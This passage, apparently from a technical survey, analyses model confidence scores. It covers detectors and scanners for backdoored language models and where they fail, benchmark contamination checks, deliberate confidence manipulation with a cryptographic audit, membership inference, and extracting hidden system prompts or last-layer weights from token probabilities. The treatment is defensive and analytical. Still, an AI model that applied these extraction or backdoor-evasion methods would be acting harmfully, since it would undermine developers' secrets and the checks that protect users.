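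Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already seen CommonsenseQA, or something like it, in earlier training, which would make it very sure of its ordinary answers too. But they also conclude that ConfGuard doesn't mistake memorized training data for a backdoor, because it flagged few of the ordinary examples from their own training sets. Both claims can be true if the amount of repetition matters. The model saw each of those examples about three times, while a popular question set may appear many times in pretraining text. If so, ConfGuard detects heavily repeated text, regardless of who repeated it or why, and could also flag a chatbot that quotes a standard software licence.

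As with the detectors for deception, false alarms would far outnumber real ones in normal use. If 10 of 10,000 requests contained a trigger, ConfGuard would stop about 530 ordinary answers at the false-alarm rate for Llama on UltraChat, so at most 2% of its alarms would be correct. That rate may be higher for long answers, since the tests stopped each answer after 50 tokens and a longer answer has more chances to contain eleven near-certain tokens in a row.

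The attacker's output was always one of three fixed sentences, but a backdoor that makes a model answer wrongly in varied words leaves no fixed sentence to detect. This may be why token probabilities were nearly useless for one of the triggered models that Asad and colleagues studied. A harmful output of ten tokens or fewer is also too short to set off the alarm by itself.

### Scanning a model before use

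STRIP and ConfGuard can raise an alarm only after someone has used the trigger. A company that downloads a model would prefer to find the backdoor before deploying it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a scanner for this purpose. The scanner relies on two observations. Backdoored language models tend to memorize the altered training examples, and a trigger in the input produces distinctive patterns in the output probabilities and in the attention heads, the parts of the model that control how much it draws on each earlier token.

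The scanner first has the model generate text without a prompt, since the output may include some of the altered examples. It then looks for recurring pieces of text and ranks them as candidate triggers by how strongly they produce the two patterns. This doesn't require knowing the trigger or what the attacker wanted the model to do.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well on a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, where the output varies, and reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. By the earlier formula for error-free runs, zero false alarms on 13 clean models is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%.

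The scanner's first step fails if the trigger doesn't leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried that step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. A trigger like this can also be worded in many ways, so there may be no exact phrase that recurs.

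*HalluProbe* (2026) looks for a similar kind of repetition in models that take images as well as text. It generates one output in a way that encourages invented details and another in a way that discourages them, then collects the words that appear only in the first. These words vary with the image in a clean model, but in a backdoored model one word linked to the attacker's target keeps recurring. The score is the gap between the shares of the two most common invented words, so shares of 30% and 4% give 0.26. The researchers set the alarm threshold using a known backdoored model, so the threshold may not suit an attack that works differently.

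### Memorized test questions

Unusually uniform answers can also show that a model has memorized the questions in a public test. This can happen by accident, because tests circulate on the web, or deliberately, because a developer wants a better score. Either way, the score is a poor guide to how the model will do on new questions. Confidence thresholds also become unreliable, because an operator who sets one using memorized questions will see few errors above it and underestimate how many will occur in use.

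*Generalization or Memorization* (2024) introduced a check called CDD, which requires only the model's text output. The tester gives the model a test question and records its answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the likeliest token. The tester then draws 50 more answers at a temperature of 0.8, which adds some randomness. For each of these, a program counts the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the first answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a distance of five or less counts as close, and the score is

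peakedness = (number of close answers) / 50

A model that has memorized an answer tends to repeat it even when its answers are sampled randomly. Under the original threshold, a question counted as leaked if its peakedness was above 0.01. One close answer in 50 was enough, since that gives a peakedness of 0.02.

*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) tested CDD on questions known to have leaked. Sela trained small language models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, on maths word problems. The training data also included 100 test questions with their answers, each copied 1, 5 or 10 times. CDD had to distinguish these questions from 100 others that the model had not seen, so guessing would be right half the time.

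Sela compared CDD with perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the tokens of a question have a geometric mean probability of 0.9, its perplexity is about 1.1. Low perplexity means that the model assigns the text high probability, which suggests that the text was in its training data. The table gives the share of questions that each method classified correctly for the largest model. The first column gives the share of the model's parameters that training could adjust. Many developers adjust only a few to save computation.

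| Parameters adjusted | Copies of each test question | CDD | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| 6% | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 6% | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| All | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| All | 5 | 51% | 100% |
| All | 10 | 96% | 100% |

CDD worked only after heavy repetition. Training went through the data three times, so a question copied ten times appeared 30 times. With fewer copies or fewer adjustable parameters, the model learned from the leaked questions without memorizing them word for word, and its sampled answers stayed varied. Even with ten copies and all parameters adjusted, CDD was right only 51% of the time on competition problems with longer solutions, while perplexity was right 98% of the time. A third method, Min-k%, uses only the least predictable fifth of a question's tokens and did about as well as perplexity.

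These figures overstate how well all the methods work, because Sela chose each threshold knowing which questions had leaked. CDD can also test any chatbot because it doesn't need token probabilities, which perplexity requires. Larger models memorize more readily than small ones, and the 2024 paper found that CDD did better than the methods it was compared with on models with about 7 billion parameters. Sela's results therefore don't rule out CDD for large models.

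Uniform answers also have innocent causes. Almost any model will answer an easy question the same way 50 times. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by concentrating probability on the preferred answer. Sela's unseen questions had a peakedness near zero, but those models had not gone through reinforcement learning. A finished chatbot might repeat itself on new questions too, and CDD would flag them as leaked. (Similar signals can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which makes them a privacy risk as well.)

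### Confidence lowered on purpose

Tampering can also make confidence too low. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender uses a model to predict who will repay, and sends low-confidence cases to a slow review that demands extra documents. It alters the model to give low confidence for the unwanted group. Many of those applicants give up, while a regulator sees few outright refusals and a system that seems cautious.

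The researchers retrained models to carry out this manipulation, which they call Mirage. For a chosen group, the retraining spreads the probability more evenly over the possible answers but leaves the correct one slightly ahead. Training continues as usual for everyone else, so the model gives the same answers as before but is less confident in those for the chosen group.

In one experiment, a model sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad categories, such as trees. The tampering targeted willows, which made up 1% of the images. The model's overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.98% to 83.92%, and its accuracy on willows stayed at about 92%. Even checking accuracy on willows separately would not have revealed the tampering.

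From the outside, a targeted applicant looks much like the Swahili speakers in Yao and colleagues' tests, whose requests the system interpreted correctly but with too little confidence to act on. In the applicant's case, however, the lender has deliberately made the model less confident.

### How an audit could find it

The manipulation affects the model's calibration. A model that is right about willows 92% of the time but has a confidence of around 0.2 is heavily underconfident. An auditor can measure this using cases with known outcomes, but the lender may refuse to hand over its model, which is a trade secret. If the lender runs the model itself and reports the confidence scores, it can make them up.

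Rabanser and colleagues solve both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their audit, Confidential Guardian, has four steps:

1. The lender commits to its model, which means that it locks in the model's parameters in a form that the auditor can't read and the lender can't change later. The auditor supplies a set of reference cases with known outcomes.
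2. The lender runs the model on every reference case and proves that each answer and its confidence came from the committed model.
3. The procedure sorts the answers into bands by confidence. For each band, it adds up the number of answers, the number that were right and their total confidence, all still hidden from the auditor.
4. The procedure checks whether the gap between accuracy and average confidence is within the auditor's tolerance in every band. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

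A proof that the scores come from the committed model isn't enough by itself, because the lender may have altered the model itself. The researchers prove that for any network of a standard type, someone can build another with the same outputs except in a chosen region, where its confidence is different. The altered network runs as designed, so a proof that it ran correctly wouldn't reveal the change. A proof that the lender trained the model honestly would help, but current methods can produce one only for simple models. The audit therefore has to check the calibration too.

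Suppose one band contains 200 borderline applicants with a confidence of 0.6, and the model is right about 120 of them, as that confidence implies. The band also contains 100 targeted applicants whose confidence the lender has lowered to 0.6, and the model is right about 94 of those. The model is then right about 214 of the 300 applicants, or 71%, which is 11 percentage points above the stated confidence. If the reference set has 10,000 cases, this band adds only 0.0034 to ECE, the average gap over all bands. Checking each band separately is therefore much more sensitive than checking the average.

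| Data and prediction | Targeted group | Share of cases | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the targeted band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, type of object | Willows | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace, age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Credit, whether a loan is repaid | Under 35, credit score below 600, wants a home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
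| Adult, whether income exceeds $50,000 | Married, in a professional job | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in all four cases.

The reported rise in ECE on CIFAR-100, 0.116, is too large to come from the willows alone. Changing the confidence of 1% of the answers can shift ECE by at most about 0.02, because each altered answer can affect only the band it leaves and the band it enters. If the published figures are right, most of the rise must come from other images whose confidence the retraining also changed. A more careful manipulation might avoid that side effect, so the gap of 0.58 in the targeted band is better evidence that the audit works.

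The signal was weaker for the two tables of personal data, which are closest to the lending example. Each prediction has only two possible answers, so confidence in the chosen answer can't fall below 0.5. The targeted people also share a band with others whose cases really are uncertain, which shrinks the gap, as in the example with 300 applicants. An auditor who suspected a particular group could measure calibration for that group alone, which in the example would show a gap of 34 points instead of 11.

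### Choosing a tolerance

No real model is perfectly calibrated, so the auditor has to decide how large a gap to accept. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a typical ECE limit of 0.01 to 0.03, with looser limits for complex data such as images. In their own experiments, with a limit of 0.03, both altered models for personal data would have passed, at 0.029 and 0.023, and both image models would have failed before anyone altered them. Gaps in single bands are easier to tell apart from ordinary miscalibration, but the auditor needs to know how large such gaps are in unaltered models of the same kind. Bands with few cases also show large gaps by chance.

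A lender could try to stay within the tolerance by lowering confidence less. In the mildest version on the Adult data, the gap in the targeted band was only 0.05, but the targeted people's confidence scores overlapped much more with everyone else's. A threshold that sent most of the group to review would also have sent many other people, making the manipulation less useful to the lender. Lowering confidence as far as possible also fails. When the researchers removed the correct answer's small lead, accuracy on willows fell from 92% to 6%, which a simple accuracy check on that group would reveal.

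### What an audit costs and what it can miss

The proofs took 0.42 seconds per case for the Credit model and 0.73 for the Adult model on a laptop. At that speed, auditing the Credit model on the study's 9,000 reference cases takes about an hour. For the UTKFace model, the researchers estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data transfer per face, so its 4,741 reference cases would take about 18 days and 6 terabytes. An auditor could use fewer cases or several computers, but a language model with billions of parameters would be far more demanding.

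A smaller reference set can miss the manipulation, because the audit detects lowered confidence only in people like those in the set. The signal faded as the researchers removed more of the targeted group from the reference set. Only a slight underconfidence remained once the whole group was gone, probably because the manipulation had also affected similar cases just outside the group. The auditor doesn't know in advance whom the lender has targeted, so the reference set has to cover many kinds of applicants. The targeted group in the Credit data made up about 2% of cases, which is roughly 190 people in a set of 9,000 but only about 20 in a set of 1,000.

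The audit's reliability also depends on who supplies the reference cases. A lender that chose them could leave out the people it was targeting. The auditor could collect them instead, but finding applicants with known outcomes whom the lender has never seen may be expensive. The audit also checks only the confidence scores, so a lender whose model hasn't been tampered with could still apply a stricter threshold to some applicants than to others.

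A failed audit doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating it as a reason to investigate. They assume that the model was well calibrated before the manipulation, but many models are not, and calibration can get worse when the applicants change. Someone other than the lender may also be responsible for the tampering. Rabanser and colleagues cite work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) in which outsiders planted altered training data that made a system abstain on many inputs, which could overwhelm the people who review its cases. In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that people can also distort a model's uncertainty without changing its answers by abusing requests to delete training data. Since a commitment covers only one fixed version of a model, the lender would need a new audit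 after each deletion or other update.

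## What do confidence scores give away about training data and models?

High confidence can reveal that a person's record was in the training data, just as it can reveal a memorized test question. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer for each training example, partly by fitting quirks of that example that don't help with new cases. A model is therefore usually more confident about a record in its training data than it would be if it had been trained without that record. Membership inference uses this difference to tell whether a given record was in the training data.

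Suppose a hospital trains a model on its cancer patients' records to predict how long a patient will stay, and lets outsiders query it. An insurer that already has a man's test results and length of stay can enter them and use the model's confidence to guess whether his record was in the training data, which would mean he has had cancer. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* that an attack does obvious damage when being in the dataset is itself sensitive, as it is here. They also cite a 2008 study in which Homer and colleagues could tell whether a person's DNA was in a complex mixture, a result that made people more careful about releasing DNA data.

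Suppose that confidence in this man's true length of stay exceeds 0.95 in 60% of models trained with his record and in 20% of models trained without it. If the insurer thought membership as likely as not, a score above 0.95 changes that to

P(member | high score) = (0.5 · 0.6) / (0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0.75

But the insurer would rarely start from even odds. If one applicant in 100 was in the training data, and the same percentages hold for everyone, the same score raises the probability from 1% to only about 3%.

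### Why attacks are judged at low false-positive rates

An attack can have good average accuracy and still identify nobody. The table compares two hypothetical attacks, one that flags many people and one that flags few.

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy, half members | Flags that are right, 1% members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 60% | 20% | 70% | 3% |
| Narrow | 5% | 0.1% | 52% | 34% |

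The narrow attack's accuracy is barely better than a coin toss, but a third of the people it flags were in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore argues that researchers should report the share of training-data members an attack catches at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. It found that most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure. *Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) had similarly argued that confidently identifying even one person is a privacy violation, and arguably a worse one than guessing weakly about everyone.

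### Comparing a record with its own difficulty

A single confidence threshold fails to identify training records mainly because some records are easier than others. Almost any model gives high confidence to a clear photograph of a cat, whether or not it trained on that photograph, and a model may give low confidence to a blurred photograph even if it did train on it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that attacks that don't correct for difficulty can't reliably tell easy records outside the training data from hard records in it. Such attacks are better at showing that a record was not in the training data than that it was.

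Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) makes the correction by measuring how models treat the particular record. The attacker needs data similar to the training data and knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The attacker uses these to train many reference models, some with the record and some without, and converts each model's confidence p in the true label to log(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out the values near 1, so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the record and another to the scores of those trained without it, and compares the heights of the two curves at the target model's score.

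For a hard record, the curves might centre on 2 if the record was in the training data and −1 if it was not, both with a standard deviation of 1. A confidence of 0.8 converts to 1.39, which is about 14 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. For an easy record, the centres might be 4.5 and 4. A confidence of 0.99 is then only 1.2 times as likely, so this higher score is almost no evidence that the record was in the training data.

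Carlini and colleagues report that LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Watson and colleagues tested a simpler correction, which subtracts the average score that reference models give the same record. They usually used just one reference model. The correction raised AUROC (here the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member) from 0.54 to 0.65 on German credit records and from 0.68 to 0.73 on CIFAR-10 photographs. But on CIFAR-100, where the uncorrected attack already reached 0.91, it changed almost nothing, and it made an attack based on the highest class probability clearly worse.

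These attacks also depend on the attacker's data. Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, consider an auditor who wants to know whether a developer trained on child abuse images, which the auditor can't legally collect. Reference models that have never seen a category give its label a probability near zero, so any confidence from the model under test looks like evidence of membership, which causes many false alarms. With one CIFAR-100 category at a time missing from the attacker's data, LiRA caught 1.4% of that category's members at a 1% false-positive rate, hardly better than random flagging. An attack that instead learns to predict a threshold from each image caught more, but still only 3.8%.

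### Three levels of disclosure

An operator can release different amounts of a classifier's output. For the earlier image, the most detailed option is the full confidence vector, which is 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.09 for "fox". A less detailed option is the confidence in the true label alone, which is 0.67 if the image shows a cat. The least detailed option is a set of likely labels without their probabilities, such as the conformal set {cat, dog}, which contains every label whose probability reaches a cutoff.

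Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, compared how much a model's full confidence vector, its confidence in the true label alone, and its prediction set help an attacker who queries the model once, as in LiRA. The full vector leaked most and the prediction set least. Their mathematical limits on the attacker's advantage (the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged) also predict that the difference between the full vector and the true-label confidence grows with the number of classes.

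The set of labels above the cutoff still leaks some information about the training data, because training on a record can push a label's probability across the cutoff. The size of the leak depends on the cutoff. Near 0 the set contains every label, and near 1 it is empty, so an attacker learns nothing from either. In simulations with ten classes, the leak peaked at a cutoff of about 0.6. Adding randomness to which labels enter the set reduced the leak further, but also makes the set less useful to an honest customer.

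Zhu and colleagues then asked what makes a model leak. They measure calibration error for a single record as

Δ = (c − p*) / p*

where p* is the true probability of the record's label and c is the average confidence in that label among models trained with the record. They assume that models trained without the record are right on average, so their mean confidence is p*. The average difference between the two groups of models is therefore Δ · p*, and the attacker's advantage grows with Δ.

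Both kinds of uncertainty reduced the leak in this analysis. Higher aleatoric uncertainty means a lower p*, which shrinks the difference. At Δ = 0.2, the difference is 0.10 if p* is 0.5 and 0.06 if p* is 0.3. Epistemic uncertainty, measured by how much confidence varies among models with different training data, makes the difference harder to detect. With Δ at 0.2 and p* at 0.5, the two groups of models have mean confidences of 0.6 and 0.5. At the amount of variation used in most of the simulations, the best cutoff on true-label confidence flags about 58% of members and 40% of non-members. If the measure of epistemic uncertainty is a fifth as large, the best cutoff flags about 68% and 32%.

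Records with high epistemic uncertainty are not necessarily safe. Zhu and colleagues varied this uncertainty while holding Δ fixed, but in real training the two move together. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed individual images through training and found that those with high epistemic uncertainty tended to be the most exposed. In one network, the correlation between this uncertainty and the speed at which an image became exposed was 0.916. The likely reason is that a network can't fit an unusual image using general patterns, so it memorizes the image, which makes Δ large. For the same reason, a patient with a rare disease is probably easier to identify than one with a common cold.

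### Does better calibration protect privacy?

Zhu and colleagues' analysis suggests that better-calibrated models also tend to be more private, since overconfident models leak more information. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*. They call overconfidence a natural defence, because a model that gives every prediction a high confidence score reveals little to an attacker.

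They trained a network to recognize 120 dog breeds and attacked several versions of it. The table shows ECE on new images and the AUROC of two attacks, one using the highest probability and the other using the three highest.

| Version | ECE | Accuracy on new images | AUROC, highest score | AUROC, top three scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 25% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing | 6% | 65% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
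| Laplace approximation | 6% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Temperature of 10 | 51% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Penalty on large weights | 12% | 48% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct breed a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1. It improved calibration and accuracy, but it also made the attacks stronger. In the standard network, training images and many new images scored near 1, so their scores overlapped. Label smoothing reduced this overlap by lowering the scores of new images more than those of training images.

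The two studies disagree, but the choice of non-members can't explain why label smoothing made the attacks stronger. The AUROC figures in the table come from new images in the same collection as the training images, and Zhu and colleagues analysed the same kind of non-member. Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested the attacks on unusual inputs, including computer-generated dogs, photographs of cats and random noise, and found many false alarms. An attack on a CIFAR-10 network mistook more than a third of the images from a similar collection for training data. These false alarms matter to someone who wants to prove in court that a company used their photographs.

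The two studies measure calibration differently, which explains much of their disagreement about whether better calibration increases or reduces the leak of membership information. Hintersdorf and colleagues compute expected calibration error (ECE) on new images, so a model improves by becoming less sure about non-members, the examples it wasn't trained on. In Zhu and colleagues' study, confidence on non-members is already right on average, and a model improves by becoming less sure about members. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.99 on members and 0.85 on non-members, and gets 60% of the non-members right. Lowering the 0.85 to 0.60 fixes its ECE but widens the gap that the attacker uses from 0.14 to 0.39. If the model instead starts at 0.99 and 0.60, lowering the 0.99 to 0.70 narrows the gap from 0.39 to 0.10. Both changes can be called better calibration, so both studies can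 be right about its effect on the leak.

Another difference is that LiRA uses the record's true label, which Hintersdorf and colleagues' attacks ignore. Suppose a network assigns a 98% probability to "poodle" for a new photograph of a beagle. That top score looks like a training image's, but "beagle" can get at most 2%, which strongly suggests that the photograph was not in the training data. Overconfident errors therefore hide non-members much better from an attacker who looks only at the highest score than from one who knows the true label. LiRA also corrects for how easy an image is to classify. Hintersdorf and colleagues did not run LiRA, so it is unknown how much of this "natural defence" would hold against it.

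Their strongest claim, that reducing overconfidence increases the privacy risk, is too general even for their own results. The Laplace approximation, which replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with a range of plausible values, reduced ECE as much as label smoothing did and left the attacks where they were. Temperature scaling is also a counterexample. An attacker with the full vector and the temperature T can raise each probability to the power T, rescale them to sum to 1, and recover the original scores exactly. That operation changes ECE without changing what the full vector reveals. (It fits the table, where a temperature of 10 did nothing to stop the attack on the top three scores.)

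Label smoothing is still a cause for concern, though, because it is a common way to train a classifier and it improved every other figure in the table. A developer can't tell from ECE alone whether a fix has helped or hurt privacy. They have to compare scores on training records with scores on new ones, preferably with a LiRA-style attack.

### Blunting the scores

Defences against membership inference are meant to make members and non-members look alike, some by changing the scores before release and others by changing the training. *DIFFENCE* (Peng, Naseh and Houmansadr, 2023) tested several on three sets of small images. MemGuard alters the released probabilities to mislead the attacker's classifier. HAMP pushes the model towards flatter, less certain outputs. SELENA trains the final model on the outputs of other models. The paper's own method, also called DIFFENCE, changes the input instead.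 An image generator produces 30 slightly different versions of the submitted image, and the classifier scores one that gets the same label as the original, so it never scores an exact copy of a training image.

| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | AUROC of best attack | The same, with DIFFENCE added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| MemGuard | 0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| HAMP | −0.2 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
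| SELENA | −2.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

HAMP shows how badly this can go for a customer who relies on confidence. Its average ECE was 222% higher than the undefended model's 0.139, which puts it at about 0.45, and in this test it hardly weakened the attacks at all. That may be unfair to HAMP, because Peng and colleagues chose settings that kept accuracy close to the undefended model's, and they note that its performance depends heavily on the settings. DIFFENCE left ECE almost unchanged, at 0.142, and added 57 milliseconds per image. Even so, an AUROC of 0.68 leaves a considerable leak. (Training with differential privacy limits the leak mathematically, at its own cost in accuracy and calibration.)

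Hintersdorf and colleagues tested the crudest way of making confidence scores less revealing, which is to raise the temperature, in their case to 10. This increased the expected calibration error from 25% to 51% and protected only against attackers who looked at the highest score or the entropy of the scores.

An operator who uses confidence scores only to decide which cases to defer doesn't need to publish them. The system can apply the threshold to the original scores and release only the answer or the deferral. Outsiders then learn only which side of the threshold a case fell on, much as they do from a set of labels.

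### Why hiding scores does not end the risk

A model that returns only a label, without a confidence score, still reveals something about its training data. The simplest attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. In one of Watson and colleagues' experiments, a network correctly classified 94.6% of its training images and 74.0% of new ones. With equal numbers of each, the attack is right for 94.6% of the training images and 26.0% of the new ones, or 60.3% overall. The attack is useless when false positives must be rare, since it wrongly flags about three-quarters of new images.

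A better label-only attack repeatedly makes slight changes to the record and counts how often the label changes. Labels tend to be more stable for training records, so the count recovers some of the information in the hidden score. Watson and colleagues cite studies in which label-only attacks were nearly as accurate as the best score-based ones. Peng and colleagues cite evidence from the HAMP study that label-only attacks fail at low error rates. Both findings can be true because an attack can have good average accuracy without identifying anyone confidently. Hiding scores therefore probably protects most people, as long as the attacker can only send queries.

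Limiting what an interface returns doesn't protect the training data of an open-weight model, because people can examine the model itself. Leino and Fredrikson describe a face-recognition network trained on a photograph of Tony Blair in front of an unusual pink background. The network relied on his face to recognize him in new photographs, but relied on the pink background in the training photograph. This was evidence that the photograph was in the training data, no matter what confidence the network reported. Their attack used this kind of evidence and did better than earlier attacks that used only the model's outputs.

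### How well it works on language models

For a language model, the natural score is the average log probability of the tokens in a text. Researchers disagreed for years about whether membership inference works on such models, partly because of poor tests. Several studies reported an AUROC of about 0.8 by comparing text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains that older and newer texts differ in other ways, so an attack can succeed by recognizing when a text was written. In fair comparisons, the same kinds of attack often do barely better than guessing.

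These weaker attacks avoided training reference models, which takes a lot of compute, so it was unclear whether their poor results were due to the attacks or the models. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target. They trained each target on its text once, as is common in large training runs.

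| Parameters | AUROC of LiRA |
| --- | --- |
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

So the attack works, but not well. Its success shows no steady trend with size, and the researchers suggest that small differences between training runs may explain some of the variation. Repeating the training data mattered more. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUROC of 0.620 after one pass over its data. Training it on half the data twice, for the same total amount of training, raised the AUROC to 0.744.

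Most people whose words appear once in a huge web collection are therefore probably hard to identify this way. A company that fine-tunes a model for several passes over a few thousand customer emails should expect a much larger leak. Sela's experiments support this, since perplexity identified leaked test questions almost perfectly after enough repetition. AUROC is an average, so by Carlini and colleagues' argument, an attacker could still identify a few records with near certainty even when it is 0.55. The largest model in the experiment was small by current standards, so these figures may not hold for a commercial chatbot.

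In 2026 experiments, Thaker and colleagues attacked a version of GPT-2 trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic, with one topic missing from the attacker's data. At a 1% false-positive rate, predicting a threshold for each post identified six times as many members as an attack with reference models. This is a small piece of evidence that, on text too, an attacker without matching data is weaker but can still identify some members.

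### Hidden prompts and model parameters

Token probabilities can also reveal information unrelated to training data. Many chatbots follow secret instructions that the developer places before the user's message. Every token probability depends on all the text before it, including those instructions.

Suppose an attacker can run the same model and has two guesses about the hidden instructions. Under the first guess, the reply to "hello" begins with "Sure" with probability 0.30, and under the second with probability 0.25. If the interface returns 0.30, one query favours the first guess. If it returns only text, the attacker has to estimate the probability by counting how many replies begin with "Sure", and needs about 340 replies for a difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors. Withholding probabilities therefore slows the comparison but doesn't prevent it. The attacker also needs a plausible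 guess to start from, which is harder to produce for a page of detailed instructions than for a single line.

Probabilities can also reveal part of the model itself. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of d numbers into one logit per token in the vocabulary. Each logit is a weighted sum of the d numbers. A tiny model might have d = 2, internal numbers a and b, and four tokens with logits a, b, a + b and a − b. The first two logits determine the other two for every prompt, so someone who collects the logits for several prompts can notice this pattern and conclude that d is 2.

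Likewise, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and d = 4,000, after about 4,000 sufficiently varied prompts every further list of logits is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The attacker then knows d, which a company may regard as a trade secret, and the last layer's weights up to an unknown mixing of the d internal numbers. If the interface returns log probabilities, which are logits with the same amount subtracted from each, the attacker can remove that amount by subtracting one token's value from all the others. The attack does not directly reveal the earlier layers, which hold most of a large model's parameters.

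The calculation needs values for the whole vocabulary, so it is harder when an interface returns only the few most likely tokens. But if customers can also add a bonus to any token's logit, an attacker can use it to get other tokens returned, a few at a time, and subtract the bonus afterwards. Rounding the values is a more reliable obstacle because it makes the relations between the logits inexact.

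### What providers return and what customers lose

The OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity interfaces that Yao and colleagues tested return probabilities only for the options that a developer lists, which are far fewer than the whole vocabulary and so reveal little about the model's last layer. But for a task such as sorting voice requests, those probabilities are the full confidence vector, which leaks more about training data than any other level of disclosure. OpenAI's rounding to two decimals reduces this leak for easy records, since 0.996 and 0.9999 both become 1.00. It does little for hard records, where being in the training data might move the confidence from 0.3 to 0.9. Rounding also harms honest users, as it was part of the reason that conformal sets worked less well in some languages.

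A customer who gets no probabilities can't use the average token probability, P(True) or the original form of semantic entropy. That leaves asking the model to state its confidence or paying for repeated sampling. Some checks get much worse without probabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues' lie detector did worse than chance on one kind of lie unless it could use the probabilities of "yes" and "no". ConfGuard, which looks for long runs of near-certain tokens, can't run without probabilities, so only the provider could use it.

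Outside auditors can also use membership inference to check whether a company trained on material it had no right to use. A provider that withholds probabilities to protect the people in its training data makes this check harder.

As a compromise, the provider can withhold the probabilities and apply the customer's threshold itself, returning either an answer or an abstention. The customer could still limit errors by first fitting the threshold on cases with known answers. But the threshold would have to stay fixed or change only rarely. A customer who can change it for each query can find the hidden confidence by repeated halving, testing first whether it is above 0.5, then whether it is above 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Ten queries are enough to estimate it to within 0.001.

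## What does privacy protection do to a model's confidence?

Withholding or rounding confidence scores protects training data only from people who query the model through its interface. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one record can change the model during training, so its protection holds even if someone downloads the model and reads every parameter.

An algorithm M that uses random numbers, such as a training procedure, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

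P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, usually no more than 1 divided by the number of records. Leaving δ aside, one record can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times when ε is 1, and about 1,100 times when ε is 7.

Differential privacy limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a patient's record was in the training data. If the attacker flags a patient 0.1% of the time when the record is absent, then at ε = 1 they can flag that patient at most 0.27% of the time when it is present. At ε = 7 the calculated maximum is 110%, which is no limit. A model trained at ε = 7 may still resist the attacks that people actually run, because the definition covers the worst conceivable attack.

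### Clipping and noise

The standard way to train a neural network with DP is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a batch of records and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the effect of each parameter on the loss. It then moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. DP-SGD changes each of these steps:

1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for every record in the batch.
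2. Clip each gradient: if its length ‖gᵢ‖ is greater than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the result.
4. Move the parameters θ by this noisy average, multiplied by a step size η.

For a batch of B records, the update is

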